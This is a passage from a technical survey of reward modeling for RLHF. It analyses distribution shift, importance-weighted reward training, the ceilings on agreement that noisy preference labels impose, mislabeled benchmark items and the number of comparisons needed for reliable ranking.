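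Here m is the number of measured designs, and R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the class can fit random labels. The mismatch is the largest difference, over all models in Θ, between a model's misranking rate on target pairs and its rate on training pairs.

More data can reduce the middle terms but not the mismatch. The mismatch is also hard to use as a numerical limit because it covers every model in the class, including those that training would never select. If any neural network in the class ranks all training pairs correctly and all target pairs incorrectly, the mismatch is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

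For a smooth version of the ranking loss, Lyu and colleagues replace the mismatch with a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of pairs, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound is therefore larger when the best designs are far from the measured ones. In their test function with three peaks, ranking errors did become more common as the comparison included designs farther from the training data.

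The proposed remedy is to train mostly on pairs that contain one of the best designs measured and one of the others. On five design tasks, this method had an average rank of 1.6 among seven methods, compared with 2.6 for an earlier ranking method. The difference in scores was small, though. On a DNA design task, the new method scored 0.686 and the earlier one 0.675, with standard deviations of about 0.05.

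### Reweighting old comparisons

In language models, the probabilities of the old and new responses are known, so developers can correct for the change without collecting new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this with importance weighting. They multiply the loss on each comparison by

w = [π_new(y_w)·π_new(y_l)] / [π_old(y_w)·π_old(y_l)],

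where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. A pair that is three times as likely under the new policy counts three times as much, so the average weighted loss on old pairs equals the average ordinary loss on new pairs.

If the reward model could represent the true reward exactly, unlimited data from the old policy would be enough to learn it, since both policies can produce every response. A limited model has to make errors on some responses. Ordinary training puts them on responses the old policy rarely produces, and weighting moves them to ones the new policy rarely produces.

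The cost is greater sampling noise. If no weight exceeds W and no loss exceeds L, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on the new policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

W·(4R + L·√(2 log(2/δ)/n)),

where n is the number of comparisons and R is the Rademacher complexity of the learned score differences. If a new policy makes some responses 10 times as likely, W can be 100, and keeping the second term the same size takes 10,000 times as many comparisons. The bound also applies to the Bradley–Terry loss, not to ranking accuracy.

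Ackermann and colleagues first tested the method on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked actions near the starting policy well, but its accuracy fell as the policy moved away, and the true reward began to decline. Retraining the reward model with full importance weights made it accurate near the new policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal.

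They then trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and to answer short chatbot requests. A gold reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, labeled about 278,000 pairs from the starting policy and judged the final responses against reference responses. The table compares the win rates, in percent, of standard reinforcement learning and a version that retrained the reward model twice.

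| Policy and task | Standard training | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The first row is an average over three runs, and the others are single runs. The method also helped when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as both labeler and judge, raising the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. Retraining added about 19% to the running time.

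The gains are large, but importance weighting probably explains little of them. Full weights vary too much in language models, so the researchers first capped them at 10 and then raised them to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore 10^0.001, or about 1.0023, so even a pair that became far more likely under the new policy counted only 0.23% more than one whose probability hadn't changed. A pair that became a million times less likely counted only about 1.4% less.

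Another change accounts for much of the improvement. At each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues also made the penalty measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single-run comparison on summaries, the win rate was 59.6% with standard training, 67.5% with only the penalty changed and the first reward model kept, and 71.7% with the full method and two retrainings. The last 4.2 points could come from the weights, from random variation, or from using a freshly trained reward model whose errors the policy hadn't yet learned to exploit. Retraining with equal weights would help separate these explanations.

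### When no Bradley–Terry reward fits

The best fit depends on the training distribution partly because a reward model has limited flexibility. Another reason is that people's preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which case even a network with unlimited flexibility can't fit them exactly.

Munos and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, training then converges to a reward that predicts, for each response y, the correct average probability that y beats a random response from the sampling policy. This reward can be wrong about individual pairs, as long as the errors cancel in the average. They also prove that if it is wrong about any pair, training with some other sampling policy that has the same possible responses would change the differences between rewards.

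In their example, three groups of people together prefer response 2 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 2, each with probability 2/3. These preferences stay fixed, but the best-fitting rewards change with how often the policy samples each response. If it samples all three equally often, each has the same average chance of winning, so the rewards are equal. If it samples response 1 half of the time and the others a quarter of the time each, response 2 gains because it usually beats response 1. The rewards are then about 0.17 for response 2, 0 for response 1 and −0.17 for response 3. If the policy samples response 2 half of the time instead, response 3 comes first and response 1 last.

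The reward model's ranking can depend on the sampling policy even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. A majority prefers A to each alternative. But if 80% of the sampled responses are C, and A and B are 10% each, A wins 58% of its comparisons on average and B wins 82%, so the reward model ranks B above A. If C is only 1% of the samples and A and B are equally common, the reward model ranks A slightly above B.

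Differences between users are a likely source of such misfit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) considers users who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. Each comparison may come from a different, unidentified user, so developers can't group users by their preferences and fit a reward to each group.

A mixture of Bradley–Terry users generally isn't a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half of the users value A at 6, B at 3 and C at 0, while the other half are indifferent. Together, they prefer A to B, and B to C, 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.98 for each pair. If a Bradley–Terry model fit these preferences, the difference between A and C would be 1.95 and users would prefer A to C 88% of the time, but they do so only 75% of the time. In this case the best-fitting reward ranks the responses correctly under any sampling policy, because users choose A over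 any given response more often than they choose B over it, and likewise for B and C. The policy affects only the sizes of the learned gaps.

One alternative is a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. Munos and colleagues argue that it depends much less on the sampling policy, because with unlimited data and a flexible enough network it can learn each pair's probability separately. It can also represent cyclic preferences. However, it doesn't give each response a score, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that handling cycles by comparing pairs directly effectively gives up on reward modeling.

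## What does agreement with noisy preference labels reveal about true accuracy?

When the test data are preference labels, evaluators can measure only label agreement, the share of pairs on which the reward model and the label pick the same response. Some labels are wrong, so label agreement differs from ranking accuracy. The difference depends on how often annotators make mistakes and on which pairs they make them.

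Sun and colleagues model annotators with a function ξ(Δ), the probability that an annotator picks the response with the higher true reward when the two rewards differ by Δ. They assume that ξ lies between 1/2 and 1 and rises with the gap, since responses with similar rewards are harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ξ is the logistic function of the gap, so it is 73% at a gap of 1.

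### The agreement ceiling

A reward model that ranks every pair correctly agrees with a label exactly when the label is right. Its expected agreement is

ceiling = E[ξ(Δ)].

If annotators are right on 75% of the test pairs, a perfect reward model has a label agreement of 75%.

Sun and colleagues calculate this average for two random responses to the same prompt. The rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ (again not the logistic function), and ξ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Here β measures how well annotators notice differences, and when β = 0 they guess.

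The rates printed in the paper are too low. They would be correct if σ² were the variance of the difference between the two rewards, but the difference between two independent rewards has twice the variance of either one. The printed rates also contradict the probability density that Sun and colleagues derive, which includes this factor of 2.

| β²σ² | Printed ceiling | Recomputed ceiling |
|---|---|---|
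| 1 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% | 88.3% |

The ceiling depends only on the product βσ, so better annotators and more varied responses raise it in the same way. Sun and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, annotators label more pairs correctly when the two responses come from different prompts, because the gaps between the responses are larger on average.

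In a simulation, the true order of the responses is known, so we can calculate how often a perfect reward model would agree with noisy labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, of which 33.6% differed from the true order. A perfect reward model would have agreed with only 66.4% of them.

### The shortfall

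On a pair that the reward model ranks correctly, it agrees with the label with probability ξ. On a misranked pair it agrees only if the label is also wrong, which has probability 1 − ξ. Each misranking therefore lowers the chance of agreement by 2ξ − 1, and averaging over all pairs gives the shortfall identity:

ceiling − agreement = E[(2ξ(Δ) − 1)·1{misranked}].

This assumes that there are no exact ties and that, among pairs with the same gap, annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's.

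Under the Bradley–Terry model, the weight 2ξ − 1 is 0.10 at a gap of 0.2, 0.46 at a gap of 1 and 0.76 at a gap of 2. A misranked pair therefore lowers label agreement more when its gap is larger, much as in the excess ranking risk of Clémençon and colleagues. The weight is never more than Δ/2, so the earlier gap-weighted bound also limits how far label agreement falls below its ceiling. For independent draws, this shortfall is at most √(MSE/2), which is about 7 percentage points when the MSE is 0.01.

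The identity also limits how many serious mistakes the reward model can make. Every misranked pair with a gap of at least γ adds at least 2ξ(γ) − 1 to the average, so

P[misranked and Δ ≥ γ] ≤ (ceiling − agreement)/(2ξ(γ) − 1).

Suppose the ceiling is 75% and the measured agreement is 70%. With γ = 1, the bound is 0.05/0.46, so at most 11% of all pairs both have a gap of at least 1 and are ranked in the wrong order. The bound is 7% with γ = 2 and 50% with γ = 0.2. Labels on close pairs are nearly random, so they provide little evidence about how the reward model ranks those pairs.

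For the overall misranking rate, the same two figures leave a wide range:

shortfall ≤ misranking rate ≤ shortfall + 2(1 − ceiling).

The lower limit holds because no weight exceeds 1. The upper limit comes from splitting each misranked pair's count of 1 into 2ξ − 1, which is its part of the shortfall, and 2(1 − ξ). The second part averages 2(1 − ceiling) over all pairs, so the misranked pairs can add at most that much to the shortfall. In the example, the reward model could misrank anywhere from 5% to 55% of pairs. The high end would require half of the pairs to be almost exact ties and the reward model to misrank all of them.

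The Gaussian model shows what to expect in a less extreme case. The table assumes σ = 1 and Bradley–Terry annotators.

| Error s | True accuracy | Label agreement | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 72.5% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 85% | 69.7% | 2.8 points |
| 1 | 75% | 65.1% | 7.4 points |

The reward model with s = 0.5 misranks 15% of pairs, but this lowers its agreement by less than 3 points because most of its mistakes are on close pairs. With 1,000 test labels, the standard error of its agreement is about 1.4 points, so evaluators could barely distinguish it from a perfect reward model.

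### If every label is equally noisy

The calculation is simpler if each label is wrong with the same probability η, whatever the gap. The ceiling is then 1 − η, every misranking has weight 1 − 2η, and we can solve for the accuracy:

accuracy = (agreement − η)/(1 − 2η).

With η = 25% and 70% agreement, the true accuracy is 90%. This could describe a dataset in which annotators sometimes press the wrong button.

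The formula overestimates accuracy when annotators and the reward model both make more errors on close pairs. For the Gaussian reward model with s = 0.5, 27.5% of labels are wrong on average. Setting η to this average gives an estimated accuracy of 94%, but the true accuracy is 85%.

### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues call a reward model order consistent if its scores put responses in the same order as the true reward. Since nobody observes the true order, they define a measurable version as the probability that the reward model agrees with the label. Their Proposition 9 connects this probability to order consistency with the true reward. It is Proposition 3.3 in the conference version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025).

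Suppose label agreement is at least 1 − δε, with δ between 0 and 1 and ε below 3/20. By Markov's inequality, the reward model can disagree with the labels at a rate of ε or more only at gaps that make up at most a share δ of all pairs. At every other gap, the proposition states that

accuracy at gap Δ ≥ (1 − ε)·ξ(Δ)² + ε·(1 − ξ(Δ))².

If ξ(Δ) is also at least ε + √(1 − 3ε + ε²) for all but a fraction κ of pairs, then overall accuracy is at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ.

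Since δε is below 0.15, the premise holds only if agreement exceeds 85%, which even a perfect reward model can't reach if label noise caps agreement at 75%. Even with κ = 0 and the best choice of δ and ε, the overall bound is 1 − 4√(1 − agreement), which is above zero only if agreement exceeds 93.75%. Guaranteeing 80% accuracy requires 99.75% agreement.

A shorter argument from the same premise gives a stronger bound than Proposition 9. A reward model can misrank a pair only if the label is wrong or the model disagrees with the label, so its accuracy at gap Δ is at least ξ(Δ) − ε. With ξ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this is 85%, compared with 77% from Proposition 9. Across all gaps, agreement of 99.75% implies that at least 99.75% of the labels are correct, since agreement can't exceed the labels' own accuracy. The model's true accuracy is then at least 99.5%, rather than 80%.

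For ordinary preference data, the shortfall identity is more useful because it measures agreement against the ceiling instead of against 100%. But evaluators then need to estimate the ceiling.

### Estimating the ceiling from annotators

Two annotators who judge a pair independently agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability ξ² + (1 − ξ)². If H is the average agreement rate between annotators, it follows that

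H ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2H − 1))/2.

The ceiling equals H if annotators always agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. It reaches its upper limit if ξ is the same on every pair. A reward model can therefore agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, because its choices don't have to be noisy.

Agreement rates vary widely between datasets. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 random pairs, and mentions 60% to 75% as the usual range. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses to their own past questions. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), professional designers compared AI-generated graphic designs, and their vote counts imply that two designers agreed on about 58% of pairs.

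| Labels | Agreement H | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, different people | 63% | 63% to 75% |
| *TaP*, different people | about 80% | 80% to 89% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, same people twice | 68% | 68% to 80% |
| *TASTE*, different designers | 58% | 58% to 69% |

If agreement is 70% and the ceiling is between 70% and 80%, the shortfall is between 0 and 10 points. The bound on misranked pairs with a gap of at least 1 then ranges from 0% to 22%.

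The designers' data also show that a plausible ceiling can be wrong. *TASTE* proposes two ceilings for how often a model can match the majority of five designers. All five chose the same design in 17.3% of pairs, four did in 36.1%, and three did in 46.6%. The first ceiling, 74.1%, is the average share of designers in the majority. The second, 76.7%, assumes that a model matches the majority on every pair where at least four designers agreed and on half of the rest.

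Neither figure is a true upper limit. If the designers had flipped coins, both formulas would have given about 69%, although no model could have done better than 50%. The true limit may also be higher than both figures. The votes are roughly what we would expect if each designer had a 69.5% chance of choosing the better design in every pair. A perfect scorer would then match the majority 83% of the time, because a majority of five is right more often than one designer.

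### Filtering labels can inflate agreement

Researchers report agreement for many datasets as Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The usual version for preference strength penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) reports this weighted κ as 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, with disputed pairs still included.

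By contrast, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report κ = 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. This selection raises κ whether or not the annotators are reliable. If five people chose between two responses by flipping coins, at least three would always match, and keeping only those three would give perfect agreement. The effect is weaker in HelpSteer3-Preference because its ratings have six levels, but a κ of 0.890 still overstates how well two new annotators would agree.

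Other ways of raising agreement may improve the labels themselves. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that κ for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people reviewed each annotation. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark with images, better instructions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%. Part of the noise in preference labels may therefore come from unclear instructions rather than responses that are hard to compare.

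### Comparing two reward models

Evaluators can compare two reward models on the same labeled pairs without estimating the ceiling that label noise puts on agreement. *DualEval* (2026) tested a proprietary and a public reward model on pairs in which a person had chosen a clear winner. On 376 general prompts, the proprietary model agreed with 74.2% of the choices and the public one with 59.6%. Misranking 1% of the pairs lowers agreement by at most one point. The 14.6-point difference therefore means that, apart from sampling error, the proprietary model is right and the public one wrong on at least 14.6% of all the pairs.

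Comparing reward models by their agreement with noisy labels requires that the wrong labels not favor one of the models. If annotators tend to choose long answers, a reward model with the same bias gains agreement by making the same mistakes.

### Wrong labels in benchmarks

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They collected answers from 114 AI models and estimated each model's general ability. Normally, more capable models match a correct label more often. Land and Bikel flagged an item if its answers better fit a pattern in which more capable models match the label less often.

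They flagged 874 items, about 5% of those they analyzed, but the share varied greatly:

| Part of benchmark | Flagged items |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat, hard pairs | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 21% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 14% |
| RM-Bench, code, hard pairs | 12% |
| RM-Bench, math, hard pairs | 3% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 checked the flags by weighing the judgments of several strong models. By this standard, 81% of flagged items were mislabeled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Because AI models supplied both the flags and most of the checks, a mistake that strong models share could look like a wrong label. But many of the labeling errors have an obvious cause. In the hard chat pairs of RM-Bench, the label favors a short response over a detailed one with an inserted error, and a small error may matter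 less to a reader than the missing detail.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) gives a more favorable result for RewardBench. Three doctoral students relabeled 50 of the items that the study's top ten reward models most often got wrong, and their majority vote matched the benchmark's label 98% of the time. Wrong labels should be especially common among such items, so this is good evidence that the labels in most of RewardBench are accurate. However, 50 items are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

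Systematically wrong labels violate the assumptions behind the ceiling. If most annotators would get a pair wrong, ξ is below 1/2 and the weight 2ξ − 1 is negative, so misranking the pair raises agreement, and a flawed reward model can agree with the labels more often than a perfect one.

Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B may have benefited from this. Land and Bikel found that it agreed with the flagged labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. About 10% of the RewardBench 2 items in the audit were flagged, so at those rates the extra agreement would add about 4 points to its score on that benchmark. The reward model may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Its training data aren't public, so Land and Bikel couldn't determine which.

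### Random mistakes and lasting disagreement

We have assumed so far that each pair has a true order, which annotators sometimes get wrong. But labels can also differ because people want different things. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a brief answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. With one label per pair, the dataset would look the same as if the brief answer were better for everyone and annotators chose wrongly 40% of the time.

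A single reward model can agree with at most 60% of the labels, whether people disagree because of random mistakes or lasting differences in preference. If the cause is random mistakes, collecting more votes reveals an order that is right for everyone. If the cause is lasting differences, more votes reveal only what the majority wants, and a reward model that follows the majority is wrong for 40% of users. In that case, a reward model given the user's identity could agree with every label.

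*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual interpretation of preference data, in which each label is one random draw from a population's preferences. The shortfall identity still holds if we treat the majority's order as the true order. A misranked pair is then one ranked against the majority, and ξ is the size of that majority.

Asking the same people again helps separate random disagreement from consistent differences between people. If all disagreement were random, people would agree with their own earlier choices no more often than with each other's. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found substantial random variation in repeated judgments. People repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones, with a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Even a reward model built for one person would therefore have a ceiling below 100%. The one trained in that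 study predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which may be close to its ceiling, but that ceiling is very uncertain because people were asked again about only 46 strong preferences.

There is also evidence of lasting disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had a strong preference. The researchers inferred the causes from the text of samples of these pairs, and agreed only moderately with each other about them. They judged that length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in a response in 14% and 24%. Unclear prompts were another common cause. But the researchers didn't test whether an annotator who preferred a short answer once would do so again.

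*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Participants chose among responses that expressed different values, such as a religious or a secular outlook, and their choices varied widely within every country. Each person saw only about 14 prompts on the main value dimensions, so some of this variation is chance. The paper also released a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so others can estimate the size of the majority instead of relying on one label.

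*TASTE* uses cycles to look for groups with conflicting tastes. If five designers ranked four designs at random, the majority preferences would contain a cycle for 21.1% of prompts. The actual rates were between 6.2% and 15.0%. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues conclude that the designers shared a weak common order rather than belonging to opposing groups. The low rates are good evidence against random choices, but they don't rule out opposing groups. If three designers always rank A above B above C and the other two always rank them in reverse, the majority order is A, B, C, with no cycle.

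## How many comparisons are needed to rank pairs reliably?

A single comparison is weak evidence, because people often choose the worse of two similar responses. In the simplest case, many people judge the same pair and the majority decides. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each independent vote goes to the better response with probability σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function and Δ is the reward gap.

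### One pair, many votes

The majority is wrong only if the better response gets half of the votes or fewer, which is at least σ(Δ) − 1/2 below its expected share. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of independent votes strays that far from its expected value. For n votes,

P[majority wrong] ≤ exp(−2n(σ(Δ) − 1/2)²).

The right side falls to δ when

n = log(1/δ)/(2(σ(Δ) − 1/2)²).

| Gap Δ | Chance that one vote is right | Votes that guarantee at most 5% error |
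|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 11 |
| 1 | 73% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 604 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 2,401 |

The logistic curve has slope 1/4 at zero, so for small gaps σ(Δ) − 1/2 is about Δ/4 and n is about 8·log(1/δ)/Δ². Under this 1/Δ² law, halving the gap quadruples the number of votes. With δ = 5%, n is about 24/Δ², which gives 600 votes at a gap of 0.2. At a gap of 2, the approximation gives 6 votes instead of 11 because the curve is flatter there.

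Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of votes needed. By the exact binomial formula, 3 votes are enough at a gap of 2 and about 270 at a gap of 0.2. Stopping as soon as one response has a large enough lead reduces the average further. If people vote until one response leads by 15, a gap of 0.2 takes 136 votes on average, and the majority is wrong 4.7% of the time. However the votes are counted, the number needed still scales as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap.

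Measuring how strongly people prefer one response to another can take more votes than finding out which one they prefer. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that if 70% of people prefer a response, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 81 votes. By Hoeffding's inequality, 38 votes are enough for the majority to pick the preferred response 95% of the time.

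The number of votes needed per pair grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs that must all be ranked correctly. The chance of at least one mistake among M pairs is at most the sum of their individual chances, so an error rate of δ/M per pair keeps the total at or below δ, and log(1/δ) becomes log(M/δ). For 1,000 pairs with a gap of 1, this raises the number of votes per pair from 29 to 93.

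### Ranking a fixed set of responses

Voting on every pair separately is wasteful, since evidence that A beats B and B beats C is also evidence that A beats C. But even if no comparison were ever wrong, sorting 1,000 responses would take about 8,500 of them. Sun and colleagues cite a lower limit of order N log N random comparisons for estimating N separate scores, and a method that needs order N log³ N. One reason for the limit is that comparisons have to link all the responses. Linking 1,000 responses with random pairs takes about 3,500 comparisons, while a typical preference dataset with that many responses would have only 500 comparisons.

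When comparisons are noisy, these counts also depend on the gaps between the items' rewards. Yuxin Chen and Changho Suh showed in *Spectral MLE* (2015) that under the Bradley–Terry model, the K best of N items can be found with on the order of N log N/Δ_K² comparisons, and that no method can improve on this order. Here Δ_K is the gap between the item in place K and the one just below it. They measure the gap on exponentiated rewards, which changes only the constant if the rewards stay within a fixed range. The other gaps hardly matter, because the order within the top K is irrelevant.

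A full ranking must order even the closest pairs. If 100 rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 2, neighbors differ by about 0.02, and ordering just one pair of neighbors by majority vote would take about 60,000 votes. It makes more sense to accept some mistakes and count them. Pinhan Chen, Chao Gao and Anderson Zhang do this in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, where they measure error by the number of pairs in the wrong order. They found that this number falls only polynomially as comparisons are added until there are enough to tell neighbors apart, and exponentially after that.

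Another option is to allow mistakes on pairs with similar utilities. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, call a ranking ε-accurate if the items in every misordered pair differ in utility by less than ε. In their model, a person adds independent noise to the utility of each of k items and reports the resulting order. The noise can have any log-concave distribution, such as a normal or logistic one, with variance at most V. Their method splits each reported ranking into pairs, estimates how often each item beats every other item, and stops when all the estimates are precise enough. It needs on the order of V/ε² rankings, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a matching lower bound.

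The number of rankings needed grows only logarithmically with the number of items, but a ranking of k items contains k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. For two items, the result gives the 1/Δ² law without assuming Bradley–Terry. If the noise does follow Bradley–Terry, its variance V is π²/6, and the better item wins with probability of about 1/2 + ε/4 when the score gap ε is small. The general inequality guarantees only 1/2 + ε/(2π), so someone who doesn't know the shape of the noise and relies on this guarantee needs (π/2)², or about 2.5, times as many votes.

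If people name only their favorite, the number of comparisons needed rises to V/(P_min·ε²), where P_min is the probability that the least popular item wins. This is also the best possible order of growth. For the four answers about the blue sky, with rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0, the version of Bradley–Terry for several items predicts that the wrong answer would be the favorite 2.9% of the time, so 1/P_min is about 35. An earlier analysis by other researchers had suggested that only about k/ε² comparisons were needed. Alovisetti and colleagues attribute the difference to that analysis's measure of error, which uses exponentiated utilities and so gives little weight to mistakes among poor items.

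### Linear reward models

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes the simplest reward model that can score responses nobody has compared. Its reward is θ·φ(x, y), where φ turns a prompt x and response y into d known features and θ contains their d weights. The features could be a language model's internal state just before its last layer, with only θ adjusted during training.

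Let zᵢ be the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison i, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss over n comparisons. Lemma 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(κ²n) + λB²).

Here Σ is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ, B limits the length of θ, C is a constant, and κ depends on the range of the rewards. The number λ is positive and can shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the last term doesn't slow the rate.

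The norm on the left looks abstract, but it has a simple meaning. Ignoring λ, the squared norm is the average of ((θ̂ − θ*)·zᵢ)² over the training comparisons. Each term is the squared error in the learned difference between two responses, or (e − e′)². This is the quantity that the mean-square bound on misranking needs. Dividing by γ² gives

share of training pairs misranked with a gap of at least γ ≤ C²(d + log(1/δ))/(κ²nγ²).

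The number of comparisons therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of features and to 1/γ², as it did for a single pair.

Both the norm and the guarantee depend on the data. If no two compared responses differ in how funny they are, the weight on humor doesn't affect the norm and could have any value. The bound would still hold, but it would be useless for a pair in which only one response is funny.

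The constant κ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible reward difference M:

κ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)).

Where the curve is nearly flat, labels carry little information about the rewards. The required n is proportional to 1/κ², which is 91 for M = 2, about 3,200 for M = 4 and about 164,000 for M = 6. The lemma as printed sets M to LB, where L limits the length of φ. But two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB, and Zhu and colleagues use 2LB when they split rankings into pairs in Theorem 4.2, so M = 2LB looks like the safe choice here too.

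Some of this growth is an artifact of the proof. Standard large-sample theory bounds the mean squared error in the differences by about d/(κn), with one factor of κ instead of two, so the multiplier for M = 6 is 405. The remaining exponential growth is real if the goal is to learn the rewards themselves.

Zhu and colleagues also consider rankings of K responses. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs and trained the reward model on those. With the same labels, fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives an estimate with lower variance in large samples.

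### Neural networks

A neural network doesn't require the reward to be linear in a fixed list of features, but the guarantees are much weaker. They depend on the dimension d of the network's input and on the smoothness β of the true reward (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives the reward has).

Sun and colleagues study a network that takes a d-dimensional embedding of a prompt and response. They assume that lopsided preferences are rare: the chance that a response's winning probability is below t is at most a constant times t^q. Their Theorem 6 bounds the error in the predicted preference probabilities, measured by a truncated Kullback–Leibler divergence, by

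a constant × n^(−(1+q)β/((1+q)β+d)) × log² n,

provided that training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss. With q = 1 the exponent is 2β/(2β + d), the usual one for estimating a smooth function.

Luo and colleagues bound the squared error in the rewards by a term of order N^(−β/(d+2β)), where N is the number of comparisons. Their Theorem 2.7 converts this into a bound on the regret of choosing the top-scored response:

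regret = O((d^β·N^(−β/(d+2β)) + √(log(1/δ)/N))^(1/(3−2α))),

where α is their margin parameter from before. The table shows how many times more comparisons it takes to halve each bound on the error, ignoring logarithms and using q = 1.

| Dimension d | Smoothness β | Sun and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 11 | 128 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 100 | 2 | 67 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
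| 100 | 50 | 4 | 16 |

Halving the regret is even harder. With d = 10, β = 2 and no margin condition, it takes about two million times as many comparisons.

Reward modeling works in practice, even though these rates, taken literally, would make it infeasible for language model embeddings, which often have thousands of dimensions. This is probably because rewards depend on far fewer than d directions. Zhu and colleagues similarly expect the features of meaningful text to lie near a low-dimensional surface. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, the inputs had 10 dimensions, but the true reward depended only on a single weighted sum of transformed inputs. With 16,384 training comparisons, regret first fell and then rose as they made the networks wider and deeper, and a broad range of sizes did almost equally well.

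The constants are also a problem. Luo and colleagues assume that comparisons link all possible responses well, and measure this by the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how often each pair appears. The bound on squared error is inversely proportional to this eigenvalue. With K possible responses, the eigenvalue is at most 2/(K − 1), even if every pair is compared equally often. The constant also contains the slope of the logistic curve at the edge of the reward range, so the bound again depends exponentially on that range.

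When Zhu and colleagues extended their lemma to nonlinear rewards, the bound gained terms that don't shrink with n, so it stayed above a positive constant even with unlimited data. In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that goes to zero in proportion to 1/√n. Their bound also doesn't require a limit on the complexity of the set of reward functions, as some other analyses do.

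The theorem requires that some setting of the network's parameters reproduce the true reward exactly, and that the allowed parameters lie in a small enough region. It also requires the matrix Σ, now built from the gradients of the reward differences with respect to the parameters, to have a positive smallest eigenvalue. This last condition fails for any reward model with more parameters than comparisons, because Σ is an average of n rank-one matrices, one per comparison, and so has rank at most n. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on at most about 1.2 million comparisons. The theorem therefore fills a gap in the theory, but it applies only to small models, or to large ones in which training changes few parameters.

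### From excess loss to misranked pairs

These bounds first limit the error in the estimated rewards or parameters. Ranking pairs correctly is a weaker requirement than estimating those values accurately, and a short argument relates the training loss directly to misranked pairs.

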